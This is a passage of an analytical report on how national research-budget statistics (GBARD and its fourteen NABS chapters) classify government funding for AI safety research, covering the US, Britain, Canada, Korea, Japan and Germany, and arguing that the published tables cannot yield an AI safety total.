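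The OECD warns that figures may be hard to compare between countries if some count only the research visible in high-level budget items and others search within those items. For example, an AI safety team in a consumer protection agency might not appear in the high-level budget but be easy to find in a survey of agencies. Two countries with identical teams could then report different amounts, even if both assign such research to the same objective.

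### The conventions for general knowledge

The research part of a block grant goes to chapter 12 even if the government hoped it would serve a more specific purpose.

If an education minister raises the block grants by 20 million and announces that she would like to see more research on AI safety, the research share of the increase still goes to chapter 12. With a coefficient of 50%, as in Austria, that share is 10 million, and the other 10 million is left out of GBARD because it counts as teaching. If she instead put the 20 million into a research programme restricted to AI safety, all of it could count, either in chapter 13 or in a chapter with a specific purpose.

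A change in how such estimates are calculated can also raise or lower the chapter's total when policy hasn't changed. Statistics Finland lists 2016 and 2019 as breaks in its series because a new method raised its estimates of what universities spend on research.

In Finland in 2023, Chapter 13, which covers other money that compilers cannot attribute to an objective, came to €653 million, or 28% of GBARD. Chapter 12 accounted for another 31%.

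Money can go into chapter 13 because the funder only wanted to advance knowledge, as with a grant for pure mathematics. It can also go there when the compiler coded a whole research council and couldn't choose one objective that covered its many purposes. AI safety research in the narrow sense may be put there because no chapter covers its objective, even if that objective is definite. Readers cannot separate these cases using the published total for chapter 13.

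Project-level coding ought to reduce the amount in chapter 13, since a compiler who reads the project descriptions will find more specific purposes. Iceland's 2023 figures fit this expectation, with less than 0.1% of the money assigned to chapter 13, but they are too unreliable to prove much. The fourteen chapters in Statistics Iceland's table add up to about 5.2 billion, while the total printed below them is 3.1 billion. The printed total appears to leave out education and both chapters for general knowledge.

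Dividing chapters 12 and 13 by field of research gives some information about content, but the division is often an estimate. Finland uses coefficients from its latest performer survey and from the Academy of Finland, the country's main research council, and updates them every year. Many changes that matter for AI safety would not show up even if the coefficients were perfect. If a research council moved 10 million from chemistry to computer science research on AI safety, the figure for natural sciences would stay the same, because chemistry and computer science both belong to that field.

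## Where does AI safety research fall in the US figures?

The United States publishes its federal research budget both by agency and by objective, so readers can work out which agencies' money goes into which chapter. Both sets of figures are in *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), report number NSF 26-309, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). NCSES is part of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research outside medicine.

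US compilers start from budget functions, the categories of purpose in the federal budget, such as national defence, health and transportation. NCSES then converts the functions into the fourteen NABS chapters. In fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, the total was $199,342 million:

| Chapter | $ million, 2024 | Share | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Earth | 2,080 | 1.0% | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration; Geological Survey; one other Interior Department line |
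| 2 Environment | 550 | 0.3% | Environmental Protection Agency; two small lines |
| 3 Space | 10,215 | 5.1% | NASA, except aeronautics |
| 4 Transport, telecommunication, infrastructures | 2,525 | 1.3% | Transportation Department; NASA aeronautics; water projects; small lines |
| 5 Energy | 6,140 | 3.1% | Energy Department's energy programmes; two other agencies |
| 6 Industrial production and technology | 2,300 | 1.2% | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
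| 7 Health | 49,032 | 24.6% | National Institutes of Health (NIH); other health agencies; Department of Veterans Affairs |
| 8 Agriculture | 3,221 | 1.6% | Department of Agriculture; one Coast Guard line |
| 9 Education | 819 | 0.4% | Department of Education; Smithsonian Institution |
| 10 Culture and media | 5 | 0.0% | National Park Service |
| 11 Political and social systems | 669 | 0.3% | Census Bureau; foreign aid; income security; small lines |
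| 12 General knowledge, university funds | 0 | 0.0% | None |
| 13 General knowledge, other sources | 15,659 | 7.9% | NSF; Energy Department's Office of Science |
| 14 Defence | 106,127 | 53.2% | Defense Department; nuclear weapons work; most Homeland Security research |

Chapter 12 is always zero because, as NCSES explains, the United States doesn't support university research through large block grants that also cover teaching and administration. Federal money for AI safety research at a university therefore comes from a particular agency, usually as a grant or contract, and goes into that agency's chapter. (The figures cover only the federal budget, so they leave out whatever California, for example, gives its public universities for research.)

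### Matching agencies to chapters

NCSES publishes the results of the conversion without a list of which budget line goes where. The last column of the table above is therefore an inference from arithmetic. If an agency's research budget equals a chapter's total to the nearest million in one year, that could be luck. If it does so three years running, luck is very unlikely. The four chapters that matter most for AI safety all pass this test:

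| Chapter | Lines added together | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | NIST | 2,300 | 1,963 | 2,140 |
| 7 | Health function + Veterans Affairs | 47,206 + 1,826 = 49,032 | 46,613 + 1,839 = 48,452 | 30,044 + 1,864 = 31,908 |
| 13 | NSF + Office of Science | 7,456 + 8,203 = 15,659 | 6,944 + 7,682 = 14,626 | 3,256 + 6,891 = 10,147 |
| 14 | Defense Department (military) + nuclear weapons work + Homeland Security + foreign security aid | 98,989 + 6,690 + 441 + 7 = 106,127 | 90,648 + 6,029 + 437 + 7 = 97,121 | 88,029 + 5,356 + 395 + 7 = 93,787 |

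Every total in the table equals the published figure for its chapter. Similar sums exactly reproduce the other ten chapters in all three years, but they can't show where every small line belongs. For instance, the federal prison system and the Bureau of Indian Affairs each had $5 million for research every year. One counts as environment and the other as political and social systems, and because the amounts are equal, the totals would be the same either way.

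A single year of figures isn't enough to establish what chapter 14, defence, covers. In 2024, the chapter also equals the whole national defence function plus Homeland Security, because two small items happened to be $7 million each. In 2025, that sum is $11 million higher than the chapter.

The conversion therefore assigns whole agencies, or large parts of them, to chapters, so a project's chapter depends on which agency's budget pays for it. NASA's money goes to two chapters because the federal budget already separates its aeronautics from its space work. The Energy Department's money is split among energy, general knowledge and defence.

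Reclassifying programmes can therefore look like a change of policy. In 1998, the government moved many Energy Department programmes from the energy function to general science. Research funding under energy fell from $2,372 million to $948 million in a year, while funding under general science rose from $2,944 million to $4,360 million. The same could happen to AI safety research. If Congress moved a testing programme from NIST to the Office of Science, the money would move from chapter 6 to chapter 13, even if the same people kept running the same tests.

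NCSES's table by objective has an error in its column for capital spending, such as laboratories and large equipment. For 2024, the table lists $182,441 million for R&D and $7,888 million for capital, which together come to about $9 billion less than the printed total. Elsewhere in the report, capital spending is $16,902 million, which makes up the difference. The fourteen objectives also add up to the printed total, so the figures by objective are safe to use.

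Only the 2024 column contains final figures. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and those for 2026 are what the president proposed in May 2025. The proposal would have cut chapter 7 by 34% and chapter 13 by 31%, but Congress rejected most of these cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), NIH's regular funding for 2026 rose by $458 million and NSF's fell by only $310 million, or 3%. The 2026 column therefore shows a large cut to US health research that didn't happen.

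### Where the safety programmes are

Four parts of the US government are the most obvious places to look for AI safety research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST serves as the US AI safety institute under a different name. NSF's computing directorate gives grants to university computer scientists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military research, which can include assurance. NIH funds medical research, including research on medical AI.

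| Programme or agency | $ million | Fiscal year | Chapter | Share of chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 2026 | 6 | 0.5% |
| All of NIST's AI programme, including CAISI | 56 | 2026 | 6 | 2.6% |
| NSF computing directorate | 910 | 2024 | 13 | 5.8% |
| DARPA | 4,388 | 2024 | 14 | 4.1% |
| NIH | 45,623 | 2024 | 7 | 93.0% |

The last three rows are totals for everything the directorate or agency funds, and AI safety is probably a small part of each. NCSES has no separate figure for AI safety in any of them. The shares for 2026 are approximate because they use the proposed total for chapter 6, but CAISI's share would still be about half a percent with the 2024 or 2025 total.

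#### CAISI

The amount for CAISI comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 and $56 million in 2026, and it requests $73 million for 2027. CAISI's share would rise from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's 2027 figure at $28 million. The difference is probably the $0.9 million NIST needs to keep its AI programme's funding level with inflation, which the submission lists separately.

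Chapter 6 suits NIST as a whole. NIST describes its mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", and Eurostat's description of the chapter mentions competitiveness. The chapter suits CAISI less well, because most of the extra money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. A compiler who coded CAISI separately might well choose defence, but the conversion does not code it separately.

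CAISI's budget is also a poor measure of safety research at NIST. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping people deploy AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The last two are the closest to safety, but they are mainly about security. Of the $16 million increase, NIST assigns $11 million to testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. If the tests are routine, the OECD's rules would exclude them. But NIST's AI programme outside CAISI includes work on measuring the reliability of AI systems, which is safety research in the broad sense. The true figure for NIST could be above or below $11 million.

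NIST's AI programme is an example of the gap between budgets and spending. NIST committed only $38 million of the programme's $51 million budget for 2025 to salaries, contracts and grants during the year. For 2026 it planned to commit $70 million, $14 million more than the new budget, presumably using money left over from earlier years. GBARD should count $51 million for 2025 and $56 million for 2026, a rise of 10%, while commitments would rise by 83%.

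The share of chapter 6 also depends on semiconductor funding. Congress gave NIST $1,157 million in regular funding for 2025, but NCSES counts $1,963 million of research there. Most of the gap is probably money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the chip industry. NCSES says it can't separate research funding under that law from agencies' other money. NIST's AI programme was 2.6% of chapter 6 in 2025, but 4.4% of NIST's regular funding.

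Chapter 6 could shrink even as its AI safety institute, CAISI, grows faster than ever. The request for 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget but cut NIST's regular funding by $993 million, partly by ending one-off projects that Congress had added. If Congress agreed to all of it and nothing else changed, the chapter's total would fall sharply.

Whether CAISI will get the money is unclear. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it for 2026, in a joint statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. The bill would not add to GBARD by itself, because an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. Most of the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December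 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for 2027 as unsettled.

#### NSF's computing directorate

The computing directorate had $910 million for research in 2024 and $852 million in 2025, or 5.8% of chapter 13 in both years. Its whole budget for 2024 was $989 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The remaining $79 million presumably went to activities that NCSES doesn't count as research.

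A typical safety grant might pay a university team to prove that a neural network can never move a robot's arm outside a marked area. If the directorate spent $20 million a year on such grants, they would make up 2.2% of its research budget and 0.13% of chapter 13. The chapter also includes polar research, biology and the $8 billion budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

NSF's AI spending is spread across its directorates, but all of its research money goes into chapter 13. An economist's study of how chatbots affect wages would normally belong to the social science directorate, and a study of driverless tractors might belong to engineering. The Congressional Research Service reports that NSF requested $655 million for AI in 2026, $20 million more than in 2024. That implies about $636 million in 2024, equal to 4.1% of chapter 13 if all of it was research.

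#### DARPA

DARPA's research budget was $4,388 million in 2024 and $4,146 million in 2025, a little over 4% of chapter 14. If DARPA paid a company $10 million to find out whether painted patterns on a truck can fool a drone's image recognition, the project would clearly belong in defence under any version of the rules. It would make up 0.2% of DARPA's budget and less than 0.01% of the chapter.

DARPA is also a small part of the Pentagon's research, and assurance work elsewhere in the department may not count as research at all. Since 2017, the US government has used a narrower definition of development, which excludes upgrades to systems already in service. This exclusion removed $50,560 million in 2024. The figures also leave out $872 million for pilot programmes in software and digital technology. If the Air Force paid for better software safeguards in a drone it already flies, the money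 would probably be in one of these excluded categories, although spending on the same safeguards in a prototype would count.

#### NIH

NIH accounts for 93% of chapter 7 (health) in the US figures. The NCSES tables divide NIH's budget by institute, and most institutes specialise in a disease, an organ or a stage of life. The National Cancer Institute ($7,094 million in 2024) or the institute for biomedical imaging ($391 million) could fund a study of why a diagnostic system misses tumours in younger women, but the tables would not show it as AI research in either case.

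Other agencies in the chapter also have reasons to study medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had $744 million for research. Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, had $1,826 million. All their work on the safety of medical AI would be in chapter 7, which is also where it would go under the manual.

### Departures from the manual

The US method often gives the same result as the OECD's rule on the funder's main purpose, because agencies have their own purposes. The results differ when an agency funds something outside its usual mission or when its mission covers several chapters.

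The largest case is the Defense Department. According to NCSES, all of the department's research counts as national defence, except that of the Army Corps of Engineers, which manages dams and waterways and had $124 million in 2024. Some of the other projects have secondary objectives such as health or space, which the OECD's rule allows if defence is the main purpose. But the US method has no step for moving the department's civil research to a civil chapter, which the manual requires.

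Medical research is the most likely example. The Pentagon funds some of it outside its main research accounts, within a $2,314 million item that also covers staff costs and other programmes. A Pentagon grant to test an AI system's advice to cancer patients would count as defence, not health, in the US figures.

Basic research on AI has the same problem. In the United States, a grant for a mathematical proof about neural networks is counted under chapter 14 if the Pentagon funds it and chapter 13 if NSF does, though the mathematicians might have applied to both. The OECD's wording would allow chapter 13 in either case.

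Homeland Security is a smaller exception. The federal budget lists most of its research ($441 million in 2024) under the administration of justice. The arithmetic shows that NCSES counts this money as defence, though little of the work is likely to be military. A study of whether face recognition at a border crossing confuses travellers with wanted criminals would therefore probably be counted as defence research.

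At NSF, everything stays in chapter 13, including research that seems to have a more specific purpose:

| NSF directorate | $ million, 2024 | Chapter that might fit better | US total for that chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in science and mathematics | 538 | 9, education | 819 |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 208 | 11, political and social systems | 669 |
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | 703 | 6, industrial production and technology | 2,300 |

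The case for moving the money is strongest for the education directorate, whose subject closely matches chapter 9. Moving the whole directorate would raise the US figure for chapter 9 by two thirds. The case is weaker for the social sciences. NSF may fund a study of how people come to trust chatbots simply because the question is interesting, and then chapter 13 is correct. The technology directorate is in between, since NSF's 2026 budget request justifies its priorities partly by economic growth.

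The US figures split research on industrial competitiveness between two chapters. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the committee supports AI research at both NSF and NIST to enhance American competitiveness. If each agency spent $5 million for that purpose on tests for unreliable AI agents, NIST's money would be in chapter 6 and NSF's in chapter 13, although both would be in the same chapter under the manual.

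The US method takes little work, and different compilers would get the same result, which is not true of a rule that requires guessing a funder's motives. It is also consistent from year to year as long as agencies keep their budget functions. Its drawback for AI safety is that the chapter gives almost no information beyond the name of the agency, which the national tables already show in more detail.

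### Research without a budget line

Even the national tables give limited detail. The federal budget has no separate account for R&D, and NCSES notes that most research money has no line item of its own. Agencies include it in general programme funding. Defence, energy, health and the environment are partial exceptions, with some appropriations labelled as research.

The figures therefore rest on what agencies report. NCSES relies mainly on 25 agencies, which fund about 99% of federal research, and adds details from their budget documents and staff. Every agency with more than $10 million a year for R&D must tell the White House budget office how much of that money goes to basic research, applied research, development, facilities and equipment. These categories describe the type of research rather than its subject, so an agency can report correctly without counting its AI projects.

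A regulator with a small research budget may not appear in the figures. If a consumer agency spent $4 million studying how AI shopping assistants manipulate their users, and did no other research, it would fall below the threshold. Omitting it would hardly change the $199 billion total, but $4 million is more than a third of CAISI's budget.

Agencies also differ in what they report as research, as the Congressional Research Service warns. It used the White House budget office's data to calculate a 2024 total of $202,312 million, about $3 billion (1.5%) more than NCSES's total for that year. The difference is 270 times CAISI's budget.

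CAISI is easier to find than most AI safety work because NIST describes it in its request to Congress. But NIST's budget tables have no separate row for CAISI, because they don't break spending down further than "Artificial Intelligence". The $11 million appears only in a paragraph explaining why NIST wants more money.

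## Where does it fall in Britain, Canada and other OECD countries?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), unlike its American counterpart, has its own row in a published table of research budgets. The row shows the institute's funding but not which objective it counts under, which depends largely on what kind of body holds the money. Outside the United States, AI safety research takes place in ministries, funding agencies, public laboratories, a Canadian charity and university departments, and the people compiling the statistics may treat each differently.

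### A unit inside a ministry: Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gives the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. If the government spread the extra money evenly over three years, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

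The department treats the whole amount as research, which may overstate the research share. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which surveys research spending across government, excludes routine testing (*Research and development expenditure by the UK government QMI*, 2026), as do the OECD's rules. If routine tests took up a fifth of AISI's budget, £12 million of the £60 million should not count as research.

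AISI also changed ministries in July 2026, when the government broke up the science department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, and science policy went to an enlarged business department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The ONS collects returns from about 140 public bodies but publishes only departmental totals, so AISI's spending will move from one department's total to another's. These figures usually come out about a year after the financial year ends, so the first for 2026/27 should appear in April 2028.

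The move shouldn't affect the objective, because the money still has the same purpose, which DSIT describes as providing "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Two chapters could fit. Chapter 11, political and social systems, includes public administration, and AISI's research is meant to help governments make decisions. Chapter 13, general advancement of knowledge from other sources, covers research whose purpose has no chapter of its own.

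### How British compilers have assigned objectives

The most detailed evidence on British practice is more than a decade old. BIS's *SET Statistics 2013* (2013), from the business department that then ran science policy, gives research spending by department and, separately, by objective. It has no list that connects the two, but some of the connections can be worked out by arithmetic, as with the American figures. In 2011/12 the total was £9,060 million:

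| Funder | Share of the total | Chapter one might expect | Chapter's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education funding councils | 24.9% | 12, general university funds | 24.9% |
| Ministry of Defence | 14.4% | 14, defence | 14.6% |
| Research councils | 35.3% | 13, general knowledge from other sources | 19.3% |

The figures for the funding councils, which paid the block grants to universities, match those for chapter 12 in all five years from 2007/08 to 2011/12. The defence figure was always slightly larger than the ministry's own research budget, by roughly £12 million to £21 million in 2011/12, so some research by civil bodies probably counted as defence. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which BIS includes among "other departments", may be one of these bodies.

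Chapter 13 was too small to hold all the research councils' money, so at least £1.4 billion of it, or 45%, must have gone to chapters with a more specific purpose. In the United States, by contrast, all of the National Science Foundation's money goes to chapter 13.

BIS also sorts spending into four British categories of purpose, again by the government's aim and not the researcher's. One of them, "policy support", covers research that informs policy or monitors developments important to the population's welfare, which describes AISI well. Policy support came to £718 million in 2011/12, while chapter 11 came to only about £127 million. The international development department alone had £226 million of policy support, more than the whole chapter. Compilers evidently didn't put research into chapter 11 just because it informed policy. They may have classified it by the policy's subject, such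 as farming or the environment.

AI safety policy has no such chapter, so chapter 13 is the better guess for AISI, though British practice may have changed. CaSE, which campaigns for science funding in Britain, notes that the government was still "attempting to classify research" by objective in its figures for 2016.

The choice would noticeably change the total for chapter 11. ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026) puts net government spending on research at £20.4 billion in 2024/25, or about £19.2 billion without contributions to the EU's Horizon Europe and Copernicus programmes. If the chapters still had their 2011/12 shares, AISI's £60 million would be under 2% of chapter 13, but moving it to chapter 11 would increase that chapter by about 22%. If a compiler moved the money because the Cabinet Office now pays, Britain could therefore appear to have sharply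 increased its spending on social research, even though AISI's staff and work had not changed.

### One announcement, several chapters

AISI's extra money was part of a larger package, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Much of it isn't AI safety research, and some of it isn't research at all. Every entry in the last column below is an inference from applying the international rules to the main items.

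| Item | Amount | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Chapter 13, except for routine testing |
| Laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £100 million | Chapter 7, as public health monitoring |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Chapter 7, for the part that is research |
| AI for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund | £60 million | Uncertain; the challenge fund might fit chapter 6 |
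| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure | £70 million | Mostly left out, since using existing tools isn't research |
| Work on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year | Chapter 11, for the part that is research |
| Fund that invests in British AI companies | £60 million | Left out if the government receives shares |

The biological laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits could pay for more computing than the laboratory's own budget does, but GBARD would not include them because they come from companies.

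### Funding agencies: ARIA and UKRI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that chooses its own research programmes. One of them, Safeguarded AI, funds research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. ARIA launched it with £59 million to spend over several years. DSIT's plans have a single line for ARIA, which rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, so they don't show whether Safeguarded AI has grown, shrunk or ended. Since the reorganisation, ARIA's parent department has presumably been the business department.

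It's fairly safe to infer that Safeguarded AI falls under chapter 13. A compiler who coded ARIA as a whole would choose that chapter because the agency funds many kinds of research. One who coded the programme separately would probably choose it too, because no chapter covers making AI safe. A different chapter is likely only if the compiler coded each project. For example, if ARIA funded a team to prove that an AI controller couldn't black out a city, the compiler might choose energy.

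Grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils, which has £9,220 million for 2026/27, are less predictable. In the 2011/12 figures, chapter 7, health, came to about £1,930 million, over £1 billion more than the health department spent on research. The Medical Research Council's £672 million probably explains most of the difference. A grant from the council to study why a diagnostic system misses tumours would therefore probably count as health.

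A computer scientist who studies how language models produce false statements would more likely apply to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. In 2011/12 the council classed £598 million of its research as general support for knowledge and £208 million as support for technology. Most of the first amount was probably counted under chapter 13. The second seems to fit chapter 6, industrial production and technology, but the total for that chapter was too small to include it.

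Chapter 6 accounted for only 0.2% of the British total that year, about £18 million, although the government spent £914 million on technology support. Net repayments of £108 million on aircraft investments may have lowered the chapter's figure, but without them it would still have been only about £126 million. British compilers therefore seem to have used chapter 6 very little. If they still do, a grant to help factories buy more reliable AI could be recorded under almost any other chapter, even though chapter 6 has the name that fits it best.

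More recent budgets may still not make the purpose of a grant clear. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* says that UKRI will align its spending with three priorities: curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and innovative companies. The first resembles chapter 13 and the last resembles chapter 6, but an AI safety project could fit any of the three. If UKRI funded a project on monitoring AI agents from the money for innovative companies because that budget had money left, a compiler who relied on the priorities would count the project as industrial research.

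AISI gives grants too. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million programme with up to £200,000 for each project. A university team could apply to either AISI or a research council to fund the same work. Under the ONS's net accounting, the grant would count once, as spending by whichever of the two paid it, not by the university.

### Public research institutes: Korea and Japan

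Korea and Japan placed their AI safety institutes inside existing public bodies. Korea's opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory under the science ministry. Japan's opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to the economy ministry and also works on cybersecurity and computing skills.

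A compiler who coded the whole of ETRI, including the Korean institute, would have to choose one main purpose. Electronics research for industry fits chapter 6, while research on telecommunication systems fits chapter 4. Chapter 6 seems more likely, because much of ETRI's work is meant to produce technology that Korean companies can use. Either choice would give AI safety research an industrial or infrastructural purpose that it may not have. If the compiler coded the institute separately, its work on topics such as models that resist being switched off would probably go to chapter 13.

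In Japan, the first difficulty is deciding how much of the work is research. IPA is not mainly a laboratory, and its AI safety institute publishes guides on how to evaluate AI systems. Developing new tests should count as research, but explaining existing ones to companies should not. Someone compiling the statistics who considered IPA a promotional agency might leave out both.

Japan's institute also works with public laboratories that report to other ministries, so spending on a joint project could fall under several chapters. The table shows how the spending would probably be classified if three of these laboratories each spent 50 million yen on making language models express uncertainty, and Japan coded whole institutions, as Finland does.

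| Laboratory | Ministry | Likely chapter |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology | Economy, trade and industry | 6, industrial production and technology |
| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | Internal affairs and communications | 4, transport, telecommunication and other infrastructures |
| RIKEN, which does research across the natural sciences | Education and science | 13, general advancement of knowledge |

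Coding by project would probably put all 150 million yen in chapter 13. The laboratories might publish their results in one joint paper, but someone reading the Japanese figures would have no reason to connect the three amounts.

### A charity paid by the government: Canada

The Canadian government launched its AI safety institute within the industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Some of the research goes through CIFAR, a charity that organises international research groups and funds individual scientists. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, handles projects that the government directs.

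CIFAR is a charity, and the rules exclude general-purpose grants to charities from GBARD, but this money is for a defined research programme, so it should count in full. Because the government is the funder, the chapter depends on why the industry department pays for the programme, not on CIFAR's own purpose. If the department mainly wants Canadians to trust and buy AI products, the money belongs in chapter 6. If it wants to prevent harm from advanced AI, chapter 13 is more suitable.

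The case for chapter 6 is stronger for projects at the National Research Council, because much of the council's work supports industry and a compiler might assign all of the council's spending to one chapter. Two Canadian teams funded from the same C$50 million could therefore develop the same method for detecting deceptive models and have their funding counted in different chapters, if one team worked at the council and the other had a CIFAR grant.

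It is hard to tell from the published tables how Canada classifies AI safety research. Statistics Canada's *Federal expenditures on science and technology, by socio-economic objectives* (2025) has figures from 2002 onwards. Statistics Canada's *Science Statistics* (2008) lists research spending by department in one table and by objective in another, so readers would have to match departments to objectives by comparing the amounts. This may not work, because an older edition shows that in 2006 Statistics Canada included indirect costs, such as legal services from the justice department, in the totals for departments but not in the figures by objective. If a department reported $200 million, including $8 million of indirect costs, the table by objective would show only $192 million, even if all its research had one purpose.

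Another obstacle is that Statistics Canada will name only departments with more than 2% of federal spending on science and technology, according to its *Federal Science Expenditures and Personnel 2026/2027*. If that spending were C$15 billion, the threshold would be C$300 million, or thirty times the AI safety institute's average annual budget. The institute belongs to a large department and has no separate figure there. If it were its own department, it would be too small to be named.

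The survey also covers the natural sciences and engineering separately from the social sciences and humanities. A CIFAR project on how neural networks store facts would belong to the first group, and one on liability for AI accidents would belong to the second. Statistics Canada's *Information for respondents* says the industry department receives the data and uses them to develop advice, but the department could learn very little from them about its own AI safety institute.

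Surveys of research performers may record the CIFAR money differently again. A professor in Toronto who receives a CIFAR grant might reasonably report it as money from a charity, although the federal government provided it for that research.

### University researchers on a block grant: Germany

German universities get most of their basic funding from the sixteen states. A state parliament votes money for professors, buildings and teaching, and the research share falls under chapter 12 regardless of what each professor studies.

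Suppose a computer science professor at a Bavarian university spends half her research time studying whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. The block grant pays for her salary, her two assistants and her office. If she switched to studying databases, the budget figures would stay the same.

She might also win a grant from the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, to hire a third assistant for the same project. That money would probably fall under chapter 13, and the foundation would record the project's title and cost. If the federal research ministry paid for the assistant under a programme to strengthen German industry, the money would probably fall under chapter 6 instead. All three assistants could write one paper together, but budget records would link only the third to the project and so would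 miss most of the work.

Britain's estimates are based on the purpose of grants rather than the subject of the research. BIS explains that statisticians sorted the funding councils' grants into those for research, those for teaching and those that might support either. They counted research grants, left out teaching grants, and treated one third of the funding for postgraduate research students as research. If a university used its grant to train ten doctoral students in AI safety, the calculation would depend on the funding that came with them and would give the same result for ten students of medieval history.

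These block grants are still large. According to ONS, the British funding bodies for higher education spent £3.4 billion on research in 2024/25.

### Where each programme probably belongs

The table assumes that compilers follow the funder's main purpose where they can identify it. Only the chapter for block grants comes directly from a written rule. The others are inferences from the official descriptions of the chapters, the bodies that hold the money and, for Britain, the figures up to 2011/12. "Medium" means that coding at different levels would probably lead to the same chapter, and "low" means that it could easily lead to different ones.

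| Programme | Amount | Body that holds the money | Chapter | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | £60 million for 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | Unit in the Cabinet Office, formerly in the science department | 13; possibly 11 | Inferred, low |
| Safeguarded AI, Britain | £59 million over several years | ARIA | 13 | Inferred, medium |
| Computer science grants on AI safety, Britain | Part of UKRI's £9,220 million for 2026/27 | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | 13; possibly 6 | Inferred, low |
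| Medical AI safety grants, Britain | Part of UKRI's £9,220 million for 2026/27 | Medical Research Council | 7 | Inferred, medium |
| AI safety institute, Korea | Part of ETRI's budget | Public laboratory | 6; 13 if coded separately | Inferred, low |
| AI safety institute, Japan | Part of IPA's budget | Agency of the economy ministry | 6 or 13; possibly left out | Inferred, low |
| AI safety research at CIFAR, Canada | Part of C$50 million over five years | Charity, with money from the industry department | 13 or 6 | Inferred, low |
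| AI safety research at the National Research Council, Canada | Part of the same C$50 million | Government laboratory | 6; possibly 13 | Inferred, low |
| AI safety research by permanent university staff, Germany | Part of the states' block grants | Universities | 12 | Documented rule, high |

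## Can an AI safety figure be worked out from the published tables?

The published tables are not enough to calculate how much of the money is for AI safety, even if it is known which chapters AI safety programmes fall under. The chapter totals give only a range that is far too wide to be useful, however many years or countries the tables cover. Narrowing it much requires information from elsewhere.

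### The range that the tables allow

For chapter *i*, let *G<sub>i</sub>* be the published total, *s<sub>i</sub>* the part that pays for AI safety research, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the rest:

*G<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i</sub>*

Compilers publish only *G<sub>i</sub>*. Neither part can be negative, so *s<sub>i</sub>* lies between 0 and *G<sub>i</sub>*. Each piece of research counts under one chapter only, so adding the fourteen chapters together counts nothing twice. The total for AI safety, *S*, therefore satisfies:

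0 ≤ *S* ≤ *G*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>2</sub> + … + *G*<sub>14</sub> = GBARD

Based on the published tables, the US government's budget for AI safety research in fiscal 2024 was between zero and $199.342 billion. For EU governments in 2025, it was between zero and €130.2 billion.

No figure within the range fits the tables better than any other. Suppose two governments have the same research budget, in millions, but only government A funds AI safety:

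| Chapter | Published total, A and B | AI safety part, A | AI safety part, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, health | 400 | 10 | 0 |
| 13, general knowledge from other sources | 500 | 60 | 0 |
| 14, defence | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 0 |

Suppose governments A and B publish identical tables, but A spends 75 on AI safety research and B spends 0. A formula that uses only those tables must give the same answer for both governments, so it can't be right for both. More years of data won't help, because each year adds fourteen known totals and fourteen unknown safety amounts.

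Excluding the chapters that seem unrelated to AI safety narrows the range only a little. Assuming that the US chapters for the Earth, the environment, space, agriculture and culture contain no AI safety research would lower the upper limit for 2024 from $199.3 billion to $183.3 billion. The assumption might also be wrong, since NASA has good reason to study whether a spacecraft's software makes safe decisions when the craft is out of contact.

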